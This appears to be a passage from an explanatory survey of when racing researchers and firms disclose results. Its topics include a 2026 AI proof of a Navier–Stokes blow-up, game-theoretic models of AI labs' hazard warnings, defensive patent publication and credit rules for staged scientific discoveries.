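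Such doubts grow during a race. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) found that firms unsure how easy an innovation will be become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their research and may leave the race. Suppose Bob starts out 50% sure that the symbols are writing and would hear immediately if Alice finished her list. If the symbols are writing, one of the two scholars will complete a list in two months on average. After two months without a list, Bob's belief has fallen to 27%. News of Alice's success would therefore have discouraged him at the start of the race but would encourage him now.

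The same reasoning applies to the organisations that could supposedly have built a transistor just from hearing that one existed. A rival's reported failure can have the opposite effect by suggesting that a line of research will not work.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

A recent case from mathematics looks much like Choi's effect. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This was one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, an AI system built by OpenAI proved that this can happen.

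Ding cites the episode as evidence that competitors respond to signs of progress, and says OpenAI began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that started sooner and was less targeted. The company heard on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and began work the same day on all the Millennium problems still open and a few others.

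OpenAI's researchers also gave the system some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 AI agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The company decided only after this result that Navier–Stokes was its best prospect, and moved agents over from the other problems. The system had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The rumour helped to start the search, but OpenAI chose its main target because of its own intermediate result.

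The rumour also seems to have been exaggerated. OpenAI later connected it with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic. When OpenAI contacted them to offer a joint announcement, it learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. A false report of success can evidently encourage a competitor as much as a true one if the competitor believes it.

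A single episode can't show how much difference the rumour made. OpenAI says it was also motivated by a model it had been training since 28 August, which was performing far better than its predecessors. The company might have tried the same problems that month even if it hadn't heard the rumour.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI heard only the news. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached the company too. If so, the case would partly be one of spillover. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that its researchers had used the pair's prompt or proofs, though the magazine reported that the company's Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly, but says it cannot entirely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

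Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published, whatever news reached OpenAI. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a competitor responds to news than of why a racer would choose to release it.

### When the leader wants a faster rival

In the cases so far, a rival's extra effort is a drawback of disclosure for the leader, but it can also be the reason to disclose. Gill cites work by De Fraja (1993) and Jansen (2004) on patent races in which the loser also benefits from the innovation. They found that in such races a firm may share its knowledge to encourage its rival to invest more.

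In the decipherment race, this motive is weak unless losing is worth almost as much as winning. If Alice publishes her sign list, her chance of losing rises from one in nine to one in three, so her expected loss is two-ninths of the difference in value between winning and losing. In return, the race ends 20 days sooner on average, which saves her working time worth 0.56. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if winning is worth less than 2.5 more to her than losing. With a prize of 20, she would have to receive more than 17.5 for coming second.

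A racer that suffers more from delay would publish even if the loser received much less. If each year of waiting cost Alice 50 instead of 10, she would publish as long as the loser received at least 7.5. Two manufacturers losing money to the same technical fault might be in this position, since each benefits from a repair whoever invents it. The example leaves out any extra effort by Bob, which would end the race sooner but also make Alice more likely to lose.

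### A warning that hints at progress

A racer may also reveal its progress while announcing something else. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted the people who could repair the software, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

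Ding models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the hazard is real and lets others defend against it. It contains no technical instructions and no direct measure of the laboratory's progress. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often than less advanced ones, so a rival that sees a warning may suspect it is falling behind. The rival then chooses whether to keep to its schedule or accelerate its next investment.

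Accelerating is worth more to the rival if the laboratory is advanced, because Ding assumes that the rival still has time to contest the market. Suppose the rival would gain 10 from accelerating against an advanced laboratory and nothing against any other, and that accelerating costs 4 once the hazard is confirmed. The rival then accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory is advanced, so the threshold belief is u = 0.4.

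Suppose that a share q = 0.6 of the laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced and the rest are ordinary. If the rival accelerates, an ordinary laboratory loses K_L = 1, and an advanced one, which has a more valuable lead to protect, loses K_H = 2. Either kind gains b = 1.4 from warning, including both the reduced danger to itself and any outside reward. Each laboratory has its own cost of preparing a warning, and these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5.

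If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would then come from an advanced laboratory 60% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4, so none would warn. Every warning would then come from an ordinary laboratory, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

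The equilibrium lies between these extremes, with the rival accelerating after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 1 from the rival's response, so it warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.4, as it is for 8% of advanced laboratories. An ordinary laboratory expects to lose only 0.5, so it warns if its cost is below 0.9, as it is for 18% of ordinary laboratories. As a result, advanced laboratories make up 60% of the laboratories with evidence but send only 40% of the warnings. That share is exactly the rival's threshold, so the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not, and is willing to accelerate after only some warnings.

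Suppose a government now wants more warnings and offers a reward that raises b to 2.1.

| Among laboratories with evidence of a hazard | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 18% | 27% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the laboratory is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
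| Chance of a warning followed by acceleration | 6% | 13.5% |

The number of warnings rises by half, and so does the chance that each one leads the rival to accelerate. The rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory doesn't change. If it rose above 40%, the rival would accelerate every time. Only 2% of advanced laboratories would then warn, compared with 22% of the others, and the belief would fall to 12%. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the mix of laboratories issuing them would see no sign that the race had intensified.

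The belief stays at exactly 40% only because the model has a single threshold. Ding shows that if accelerating costs some rivals more than others, their belief rises somewhat with the reward, though by less than it would if they didn't respond. The model also leaves out direct evidence of progress, whereas Anthropic published a summary of its AI model's test results alongside its warning. OpenAI expanded access to its own cybersecurity programme a week later, but Ding notes that we can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

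### Whether the warnings still reduce danger

Warnings may still be worthwhile even if they sometimes speed up a rival. Suppose, using Ding's figures, that the defences prompted by a warning lower the chance of a shared accident by 3 percentage points, while an accelerating rival raises it by 4. If the rival accelerates half the time, each warning lowers the chance by 1 percentage point on average. If it accelerates 75% of the time, the two effects cancel out, and any larger reward makes warnings harmful on balance. The accident risk is lowest when b is 1.05. Fewer laboratories warn at that level, but the rival accelerates after only 37.5% of warnings.

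Warnings can increase the risk of accidents when laboratories are rewarded for publishing them. Without a reward, a laboratory gains from a warning only if it lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too, so it won't publish one that raises that chance. Ding concludes that unrewarded warnings must reduce the risk of accidents even though they provoke rivals. This assumes that the laboratory and everyone else face the same accident. A company might still publish a warning that protected its own customers, even if the faster race endangered other people.

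Ding also considers letting laboratories report to defenders confidentially. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.15 to the laboratory instead of 1.4 because it reaches fewer defenders. If the rival accelerated after more than one in eight public warnings, an advanced laboratory would rather report confidentially and lose the 0.25, so in equilibrium the rival accelerates after exactly one in eight. About half of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. The rival still believes that 40% of public warnings come from advanced laboratories, but far more laboratories report than before, including 23% of the advanced ones.

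### When the lead is too large to catch

These results all assume that the rival still has a chance of catching up. If the laboratory's lead were insurmountable, the rival would gain less by accelerating against an advanced laboratory than against an ordinary one, and Ding notes that news of progress would then discourage the rival. Advanced laboratories would have more reason to warn, because disclosure would work as a deterrent. Disclosure also deters the follower in Gill's model, but there the follower quits because it learns that the leader will continue.

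Fudenberg and colleagues showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of a race. This depends on whether a firm that is behind, meaning its expected wait until discovery is longer, can leapfrog the leader. If one lucky result could put the follower in front, news of a lead is less likely to make it quit. Predicting the response to an announcement therefore requires knowing how the research advances as well as how far apart the racers are.

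A rival's tendency to speed up can even help the leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two AI companies that both prefer to develop slowly enough to avoid a disaster. Each holds back as long as the other appears to, and races if it finds that the other has not. The threat of a race is a weak deterrent if cheating takes long to discover. A company that secretly works at full speed for six months, while its rival keeps to 60% of full speed, gains a lead equal to 2.4 months of full-speed work before the rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a product.

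## Publishing to move the finish line of a patent race

A publication can hurt a rival in a patent race even if it doesn't change what the rival knows or believes, because it adds to the prior art and so moves the finish line. Lawyers call an article released for this purpose a defensive publication.

Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, gives the example of two firms working on a computer chip. One has a design 10% faster than the best existing chip, enough to earn a patent, while its rival's design is only 5% faster, which is not enough. If the rival publishes its design, the better chip is then slightly less than 5% faster than the prior art, and its maker may get no patent either.

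The rival may publish because it has given up on the patent and only wants to keep using the technology without paying for a licence, or because it still wants the patent and needs time to catch up. Economists have modelled both motives, but it is hard to tell from a firm's publications which one it had.

### What a publication has to contain

An invention fails the novelty test only if a single earlier document discloses every element of it. An examiner may combine several documents to show that the invention is obvious, provided there was some reason to read them together. A follower can therefore block a patent without finishing the invention, by publishing the piece that makes the rest obvious.

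The publication must explain its subject well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, but it needs no peer review and hardly any readers. An American court accepted as a publication a doctoral dissertation that a German library had indexed. Some firms use their own websites. Ponce (2007), in *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, mentions the telephone headset maker Plantronics, which had found a way to reduce microphone noise but couldn't use it yet, and posted a description online.

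Parchomovsky expects hindsight to help the publisher, because people overestimate how predictable something was once it has happened. But Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) point out in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* that American courts treat other firms' failure to make an invention as strong evidence that it wasn't obvious, which helps the rival. A follower that publishes half of an invention and then struggles with the other half has documented such a failure. If it waits and copies the finished product, a court may also treat the copying as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious.

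### Whose publications count, and until when

The United States used to give a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if somebody else applied earlier. The America Invents Act of 2011 gives it to the first inventor to file, for applications filed on or after 16 March 2013. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in a draft of *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, illustrate the change with two biologists. One discovers a gene-editing technique on 1 January and files on 10 May. The other discovers it on 1 March and files on 10 April. The new rule gives the patent to the second biologist, whereas the old rule would have given it to the first, who could prove her discovery date with a laboratory notebook.

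The change also affects what outsiders can do. Suppose a third biologist had published the technique on 1 April. Under the old rule, the first biologist could still have obtained the patent by proving her January date, since she filed within a year of the publication. Under the new rule, neither of the first two biologists could, because neither had filed by 1 April.

Under American law, inventors' own publications don't count against an application they file within a year. A rival's later publication of the same material doesn't count either. But a rival can still spoil the application by publishing something different, such as an improvement. A commentary from LAIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in Los Angeles, argues on similar grounds that this one-year grace period is worth little under the new law, though it also reports objections from other practitioners.

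Many other countries have no such grace period, so an inventor who publishes first may lose the patent. *International patent families*, a study of how applicants file across borders, warns that any leak before the first application lets competitors use the invention legally and may prevent anyone from ever patenting it. A firm that wants patents abroad therefore has a strong reason to file before it publishes. Even in the United States, an inventor who misses the one-year deadline can lose the patent. In the case *In re O'Farrell*, two of three applicants had described their findings in a scientific paper more than a year before filing, and the court ruled that their paper had made the invention obvious.

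### Publishing to spoil a rival's patent

Economists who modelled patent races before Parchomovsky assumed that the loser did nothing further. He uses a dice game to describe a race in which the loser can publish. Each of two firms pays $1 to roll a die with a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three, and may then pay another $1 to roll again. A firm's total is its advance over the prior art. A patent requires an advance of 6, so a firm must roll two 4s to get one. The patent is worth $20 to its owner and nothing to the other firm, and if both firms roll two 4s, each has an even chance of getting it.

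After the second roll, a firm with a total of 5 can publish. A rival with a total of 8 is then only 3 ahead of the prior art and gets no patent. Both firms sell the product and earn $8 each.

| Two equal firms | Without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody gets a patent | 43.75% | 18.75% |
| Chance that a publication blocks a patent | 0% | 25% |
| Total research spending | $3.00 | $3.50 |
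| Expected profit of each firm | $2.88 | $2.13 |

Each firm expects to earn $0.75 less when publication is possible, yet research spending rises. A firm that rolls a 1 first can no longer win the patent and would normally quit. But if its rival has rolled a 4, a second roll gives the firm a one in four chance of blocking a patent and earning $8. That chance is worth $2 and the roll costs only $1, so the firm rolls again.

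When the two firms are unequal, publication helps the weaker one. If one firm rolls a 4 two times in three, publication lowers its expected profit from about $6.1 to $4.2 and raises its rival's from $2.4 to $2.5.

The leader would do better to pay its rival not to publish, because the two firms together earn only $16 if the rival publishes, compared with $20 if the leader gets a patent. If they split the extra $4 equally, the leader pays the rival $10. Parchomovsky doubts that firms often make such deals, because a leader can't easily tell real threats from empty ones, and paying one firm would invite demands from others. He also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow on the difficulty of selling an idea that the buyer must see first.

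Lichtman and colleagues answer that Arrow's problem doesn't arise for a firm that is about to publish anyway. It can show the finished article during the talks and lose nothing if they fail. Lichtman and colleagues still consider such deals unlikely, because the leader may file its application while the firms are negotiating, and an agreement between competitors to keep research quiet may break antitrust law.

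### Why a follower might not publish

Eisenberg (2000) replied to Parchomovsky within months in *The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art*. According to Lichtman and colleagues, she examined how the prior-art rules apply to a follower's disclosures. Lichtman and colleagues worked through the same rules and concluded that followers would rarely be able to use the strategy, or want to.

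Under the law of the time, the effect of a publication depended largely on when an inventor had conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and complete idea of it. A leader that had conceived the invention before a follower published, and then worked diligently, could disregard the publication if it filed within a year. The follower's article might even help the leader finish. An article published before the leader's conception did count against the leader's patent, but at that stage the follower could still win the race, so publishing would devalue a patent it might win itself.

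Lichtman and colleagues reduce this trade-off to a single condition. Let x be the value of the full patent and αx its value after a publication. Let v be what the follower can earn from products that the patent no longer covers, and let p be its chance of overtaking the leader. The follower gains by publishing only if

v > p(1 − α)x.

Suppose the patent is worth 100 and publication would reduce its value to 40. A follower with a one in four chance of winning loses 15 on average by publishing, so publishing is worthwhile only if the unpatented products are worth more than 15 to it. They may not be worth that much, since anyone can enter the market.

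The America Invents Act has since removed much of the legal obstacle. A follower's article now counts against the leader if it is published before the leader files, even if the leader's notebooks prove that it invented first. Parchomovsky predicted in 2000 that a first-to-file rule would make blocking publications easier. The economic objection remains, because a follower with a real chance of winning still has something to lose by publishing. The leader can also protect itself by filing sooner.

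### When the leader gains

Lichtman and colleagues thought that leaders had better reasons to publish than followers did. In one of their examples, two firms must each spend 35 to continue racing for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and expects a profit of 25. The follower has a 40% chance and expects 5.

The leader then publishes part of its work. Some of what it might have patented is now public, so the patent is worth only 70, and the follower has learned enough to raise its chance of winning to 45%. But 45% of 70 is 31.5, less than the 35 the follower would have to spend, so it quits. The leader now expects to net 70 − 35 = 35, which is 10 more than before.

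Here the leader drives out its rival by making the prize smaller, whereas Gill's leader drives it out by showing that it will continue. Lichtman and colleagues also allow for a disclosure that shows a follower how far behind it is. In the example, the leader gains from publishing only because it is certain to get the patent once it is alone. If its chance of getting the patent were 80%, it would expect 56 − 35 = 21 after publishing, and would do better not to publish.

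Parchomovsky suggested that a leader worried that a follower's publication would block its patent could also protect itself by publishing its own results first and filing within a year. Lichtman and colleagues objected that this would not stop the follower from publishing and would only start the leader's one-year filing deadline. Their objection is weaker today because a leader that publishes first is protected against a rival's later publication of the same material.

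### Publishing to prolong the race

A publisher in the dice game can't win the patent afterward because the game is over, but in a longer race it might. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, argue that a firm that still hopes to win can benefit from publishing, because this raises the standard for a patent and keeps the race going. They dispute the usual view that firms create prior art only when they don't want a patent on the subject themselves.

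An invented example shows how much this can matter. A patent requires three steps beyond the prior art. The leader has taken two and the follower one, along the same path. In each round, one of the two advances by a step, with equal chances. The leader needs one more step, so the follower wins only if it advances twice in a row, a 25% chance. The race lasts 1.5 rounds on average.

Now the follower publishes its step. The leader learns nothing, because it took the same step earlier. But the finish line moves one step farther away, so the leader needs two more steps and the follower three. The follower wins if it would take at least three of the next four steps, which has a probability of 5/16, or 31.25%. The expected length of the race rises to 3.125 rounds.

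A longer race costs more. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and each round costs each firm c. Publishing raises the follower's expected winnings by 6.25 and its expected costs by 1.625c, so the follower gains only if c is below about 3.8. If both firms stay in, publishing always leaves the leader worse off, because it lowers the leader's chance of winning and raises its costs.

These figures assume that the published step counts against both firms. Under the American grace period, it wouldn't count against the follower if that firm filed within a year.

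| Who publishes the first step | Steps the leader still needs | Steps the follower still needs | Follower's chance of winning | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Follower, without a grace period | 2 | 3 | 31.25% | 3.125 |
| Follower, filing within the grace period | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Leader, filing within the grace period | 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 1.75 |

The grace period thus makes publication far more effective in this race and makes it important to publish first. Both firms have taken the first step, and whichever publishes it raises the standard for the other but not for itself. A firm that also wants patents in countries with stricter rules would have to give those patents up to use this advantage.

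The leader can also gain without a grace period if a longer race makes its rival quit. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000) note in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, an earlier version of the argument, that prolonging a race raises its cost and may discourage a follower. Suppose that each round costs the follower 12 but the leader only 5. The follower initially expects a profit of 7 and stays. If the leader publishes the first step, the follower expects to lose 2 even if it plans to quit as soon as it falls further behind, so it leaves immediately. The leader must now take two steps instead of one. If it still advances in half of all rounds, the two steps take four rounds on average, and its expected profit rises from 67.5 to 80.

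### Waiting until the rival is close

Prolonging the race is costly, so a follower shouldn't publish before it has to. In *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, Bar (2006) models a race with many stages and finds that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning.

The toy race gives the same result if it starts earlier. Suppose that a patent requires five steps and that the leader has taken three and the follower two. Only the follower may publish, and only once, and publishing adds one step to what each firm still needs. If the follower never publishes, it wins 31.25% of the time. If it publishes immediately, it wins 34.4% of the time and the race lasts 4.8 rounds on average. If it waits until it is behind and the leader is one step from the finish, it wins 35.9% of the time and the race lasts 4.4 rounds on average. Waiting is better because the follower may catch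 up without needing to publish.

Bar also finds that patient firms publish more, as one would expect when publishing delays the prize. Firms with a higher probability of success also publish more. Publication can replace research spending, since a follower can respond to a lead by working faster or by publishing to make the race longer. If the firms differ, a firm that isn't behind may also have a reason to publish. A strong firm is more likely to win a longer race, and a firm that already owns a patent may want to protect its profits from a successor.

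A follower can time its publication this way only if it knows that its rival is close. Bar assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, but real firms have to guess from their rivals' past patents, conversations between researchers, or people they have hired away. A firm that wrongly thinks it is losing may publish a step unnecessarily, and one that underestimates its rival may publish after the rival has filed.

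If both firms can publish repeatedly, a small gain to each from publishing can make the race much longer. In the three-step race without a grace period, whichever firm is one step behind might publish every time its rival comes within a step of the finish. The original follower's chance of winning then rises from a quarter to a third, but the race lasts eight rounds on average instead of 1.5. The firms publish an average of four steps between them.

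### When the publication helps the rival's research

In the toy race, the leader learns nothing from the follower's publication. In practice, two firms rarely follow exactly the same path, and even a leader may learn something from a follower's work. Valentine and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of scientists in American industrial laboratories rated publications a moderately or very important source of information about competitors' research, and 49% rated patents that way.

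Ponce studies this cost, but in his model the discloser is a firm that already has an innovation and fears that a rival will patent a related one. Any disclosure makes the rival less likely to get a patent, which discourages the rival's research, but it also makes that research cheaper, which encourages it.

Suppose that the innovator earns 10 if the rival's research fails, 6 if it succeeds but the rival gets no patent, and 2 if the rival gets one. The rival earns 2, 6 and 10 in the same cases. A successful rival has a 75% chance of getting a patent if the innovator keeps quiet and a 25% chance if the innovator discloses. The rival chooses how much to spend, and its costs rise with the square of its chance of success. Suppose these costs lead it to choose a 50% chance of success when the innovator keeps quiet. The innovator then expects to earn 6.5.

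If the disclosure taught the rival nothing, the rival would cut its research, lowering its chance of success to 36%, and the innovator's expected payoff would be 8.2. If the disclosure halved the rival's costs, the rival would choose a 71% chance of success, and the innovator's expected payoff would be 6.4. So the innovator should disclose unless doing so cuts the rival's costs by about half or more.

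Ponce uses the model to ask whether patent offices should accept smaller advances. A lower standard makes a rival's patent more likely, which gives the innovator more reason to block it. But it also makes any help the innovator gives more likely to end in a patent for the rival. If disclosures help rivals a lot and do little to block their patents, a lower standard leads to less disclosure and may reduce research too. Ponce suspects that software, semiconductors and biotechnology are like this, and suggests that a higher standard would encourage disclosure there.

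Parchomovsky also thinks that a higher standard would lead to more publication. But he warns that some firms may then decide the research isn't worth starting, because the further an inventor has to go to earn a patent, the more chances a rival has to block it.

### Whether society gains

A patent lets its owner charge more than the competitive price, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without it. A publication spreads knowledge without this effect. It also usually appears sooner than a patent, because a firm can publish results before it has a working invention. In the dice game, new information becomes public 43.75% of the time whether or not publication is possible, but when it is possible, there is no monopoly in more than half of those cases. Parchomovsky expects the greatest benefits in fields such as biotechnology, where many researchers need the same basic results,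 and communications, where products are more useful if everybody adopts the same standard.

He weighs this against the cost of monitoring competitors and the money followers spend only to remain able to spoil someone else's patent. Lower expected profits may also keep firms out of a race. Lichtman and colleagues are unsure whether that would be bad, because winner-take-all contests tend to attract too many entrants.

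When a publication prolongs a race without ending the chance of a patent, the public waits longer for the product but gets a better one. After one publication in the three-step race, the winner's invention is four steps beyond the original prior art instead of three. Anyone may use the published step, so the monopoly covers a smaller part of the product. But the product arrives 1.625 rounds later. Suppose that an unfinished product is useless and that each step in a finished one is worth 1 to the public per round. The public then loses 3 × 1.625, or about 4.9, from the delay, and the extra step takes almost five rounds of use to make up for it. This calculation leaves out the firms' additional costs and assumes that nobody would have added the fourth step later, so it probably overstates the benefit of the longer race.

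An inventor may even want a narrower monopoly. Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky (2003) argue in *The Value of Giving Away Secrets* that other firms are more willing to invest in improvements if they know the original inventor can't later demand a large share of the proceeds. The inventor gives up the power to make that demand by publishing part of what it could have patented. If the improvements make its remaining patent more valuable, both sides gain. This benefit comes from work done after the invention, so it doesn't depend on making the race longer.

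### Evidence from firms

According to Lichtman and colleagues, Eisenberg found some evidence that firms trailing in the race to map the human genome published hoping to thwart their rivals' patents. This evidence fits Parchomovsky's account, in which the loser wants to keep knowledge free, but it wouldn't show that these firms wanted more time to win patents of their own.

IBM is a better example of a firm that publishes and patents at the same time. From 1958 to 1998 it published the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which contained short descriptions of its employees' inventions. Baker and colleagues report evidence that IBM made disclosures of the kind in their model. IBM's later patents cite the bulletin, which suggests that the company hadn't abandoned the subjects it wrote about.

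But these citations don't show that IBM meant to prolong any race. It may have published minor inventions to keep the right to use them and patented more important ones in the same field. A patent's citation of the bulletin shows that the earlier item was relevant, but not that a competitor was close to winning when it appeared or that it delayed anyone.

The America Invents Act provides a more direct test, because it made blocking publications more effective on a known date. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in the published version of *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, asked whether firms responded by publishing more in the technologies where they were behind. Their 2024 draft covers 821 companies and compares 2008–2010 with 2013–2015. It counts a company as lagging in a technology if the technology's share of the company's patents is in the bottom quarter among companies active in that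 technology. By this measure IBM lagged in aircraft, which made up 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's.

After the change, companies increased their scientific publications in fields related to their lagging technologies by 2.5% relative to fields related to their other technologies. For a company with 40 papers a year in those fields, that is one extra paper a year. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly chose which of each company's technologies to label as lagging.

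Other results in the draft also suggest that patent strategy played a part. The increase was larger in technologies where inventors often moved between companies, since such moves would help a company judge its position in the race. It was also larger among companies that relied mainly on American patents. These companies had more to gain from the new rule, because other countries already gave patents to the first to file, and they had less to lose abroad by publishing.

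Patent examiners also rejected more of the competitors' applications for lack of novelty or for obviousness, which Valentine and colleagues take as a sign that the publications worked. But they compare rejection rates across whole technologies and don't trace individual rejections to the lagging companies' papers.

The lagging companies also filed fewer patents in these technologies after the change and were more likely to stop patenting there. This fits companies publishing so they can keep using a technology better than it fits companies publishing to gain time to win the patent. It also fits a simpler explanation, that companies leaving a field let their scientists publish their remaining results. If companies were prolonging races, some of them should have later won patents in the technologies where they had published, and their rivals' successful applications should have come later or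 claimed larger advances, but rejection rates don't measure either outcome.

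## When scientists publish each stage for credit

In the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes knew how a laser should work but hadn't built one. They published the design and applied for a patent. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, considers whether this was wise. The article soon made them famous, and their patent application succeeded, while a similar one that Gordon Gould filed several months later failed. But publication also set off a race among American laboratories and gave crucial help to Schawlow and Townes's competitors. Another physicist, Theodore Maiman, built the first working laser in May 1960.

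The priority rule applies to each publishable stage as well as to the final discovery. A scientist who has solved a stage can publish it and get the credit, but her rivals then catch up with her. Or she can keep the result secret and start the next stage alone, at the risk that a rival solves the same stage and publishes first.

### The condition for publishing immediately

Suppose Alice has finished her sign list, and the prize of 20 is now divided between the list and reading the signs. Let V₁ and V₂ be the credit for the two stages, and d₁ and d₂ their difficulties. Alice has ability h, and her rivals' abilities add up to r. Assume her rivals publish whatever they solve, and ignore the cost of her time for now.

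Consider what Alice risks and gains by waiting one more day. Her rivals solve the first stage at rate r/d₁, and if they do so that day, she loses V₁. She solves the second stage at rate h/d₂, and if she does so that day, she collects V₂ without having to race for it. In an open race she would have lost V₂ with probability r/(h + r), so avoiding the race is worth V₂ · r/(h + r) to her. Publishing immediately is at least as good as waiting if

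V₁ · r/d₁ ≥ V₂ · (h/d₂) · r/(h + r).

Dividing both sides by r gives

V₁/d₁ ≥ (V₂/d₂) · h/(h + r).

The left side is the credit the first stage earns per unit of difficulty. The right side is the same ratio for the second stage, multiplied by the scientist's share of total ability. Because the race is memoryless, the comparison gives the same result every day, so Alice either publishes immediately or waits until somebody finishes a stage.

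Alice has two-thirds of the total ability and the two stages are equally difficult, so she publishes the list if it earns at least two-thirds as much as the reading, which means at least 8 of the 20. Bob has one-third of the ability, so he publishes the list if it earns at least 5. If it earned 6, only Bob would publish it.

The scientist has more reason to publish the first stage when it is valuable, because she has more to lose by waiting, and when it is easy, because her rivals will soon solve it too. She also has more reason to publish if her ability is low, because a slow scientist can't do much with a head start. Strong rivals favour publishing on balance. They would be harder to beat in an open race for the second stage, which makes a head start more valuable, but they are also more likely to publish the first stage before her. The second effect is larger because the risk of losing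 V₁ grows in proportion to the rivals' ability, whereas a head start can never be worth more than V₂.

### From two equal scientists to many unequal ones

Boyer modelled two scientists who work through a chain of stages. Each scientist has the same chance p of solving her current stage in each period. If all stages are equally difficult and earn equal credit, a scientist does better by publishing each one immediately than by holding all her results until the end, whatever her rival does. This holds even though Boyer chose assumptions unfavourable to publishing, namely that the scientists care only about their own credit and that a published stage gives the rival everything its author knows.

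The stages need not be equal for this to hold. With two equally difficult stages, a scientist should withhold the first only if the second earns more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much credit, which is about twice as much when research is slow and p is small. This agrees with the condition above, because each of two equal scientists has half the total ability. But Boyer compares only publishing everything immediately with publishing everything at the end, and doesn't consider scientists who publish some stages and withhold others.

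*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) models any number of scientists with different abilities, who may delay a result for as long as they like or share it only with chosen colleagues. The paper proves that it is an equilibrium for everyone to share immediately if the condition above holds for every scientist and every pair of earlier and later stages. The condition is hardest to meet for the most able scientist, so early stages must earn enough credit to meet it for her.

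Private groups need even more credit for an early stage before they will publish it, because colleagues who pool their results act like one scientist with their combined ability. With five equal scientists, each acting alone would publish a first stage that earned at least a fifth as much credit per unit of difficulty as the second. Four of them working together against the fifth would publish it only if it earned at least four-fifths as much. Credit proportional to difficulty is enough to prevent secrecy by both individuals and groups. It also encourages sharing when a project branches and some stages can be solved in any order, though the lower thresholds no longer guarantee sharing in such projects.

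These results show that if everyone else shares, each scientist will want to share too. They don't rule out another equilibrium in which scientists withhold their results because others do. Banerjee and colleagues could rule that out only by assuming that enough scientists commit to sharing in advance.

### Why sharing can be the only equilibrium

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, removes the need for such a commitment. The model is almost the same, but it assumes Proportional Credit, which means that each stage earns at least as much credit as any later stage, relative to the time each scientist would need to solve it. Immediate sharing is then the unique equilibrium. It is also strict, so a scientist who alone begins to withhold results expects to earn less credit.

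Heesen's (2017) proof in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* starts with a scientist who publishes everything while some others withhold results. Their secrecy keeps each stage open longer on average. Under Proportional Credit, early stages bring at least as much credit per unit of time as later ones, so she receives more credit than she would if everyone shared. Because the total credit for the project is fixed, at least one scientist who withholds results must receive no more than under full sharing, and would receive more by switching to immediate publication. So no pattern that includes secrecy can be an equilibrium.

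The gain from publishing can be small. In one of Heesen's examples, two equally difficult stages earn 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish immediately, the faster one expects 24 units and the slower one 8. Withholding the first stage would lose the faster scientist only 0.75 units and the slower one 2.25. In another example, the scientists are equally fast but solve the second stage three times as quickly as the first. The second stage earns too much credit for its difficulty, so both scientists withhold the first.

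Proportional Credit is stricter than simple cases require. If the sign list earned 9 and the reading 11, Alice would still publish the list, even though it would earn less credit than its difficulty warrants. Heesen shows that with two scientists and two stages, sharing remains the unique equilibrium in such cases.

The result depends more on several other assumptions. The scientists all stay until the project is finished, and they always finish it eventually. Each has a constant success rate on any given stage, and publication brings everyone to the same stage. Credit for a stage is fixed in advance and goes only to the first to publish. The result doesn't depend on whether scientists know about their rivals' unpublished progress, and it still holds if they maximise credit per unit of time instead of total credit.

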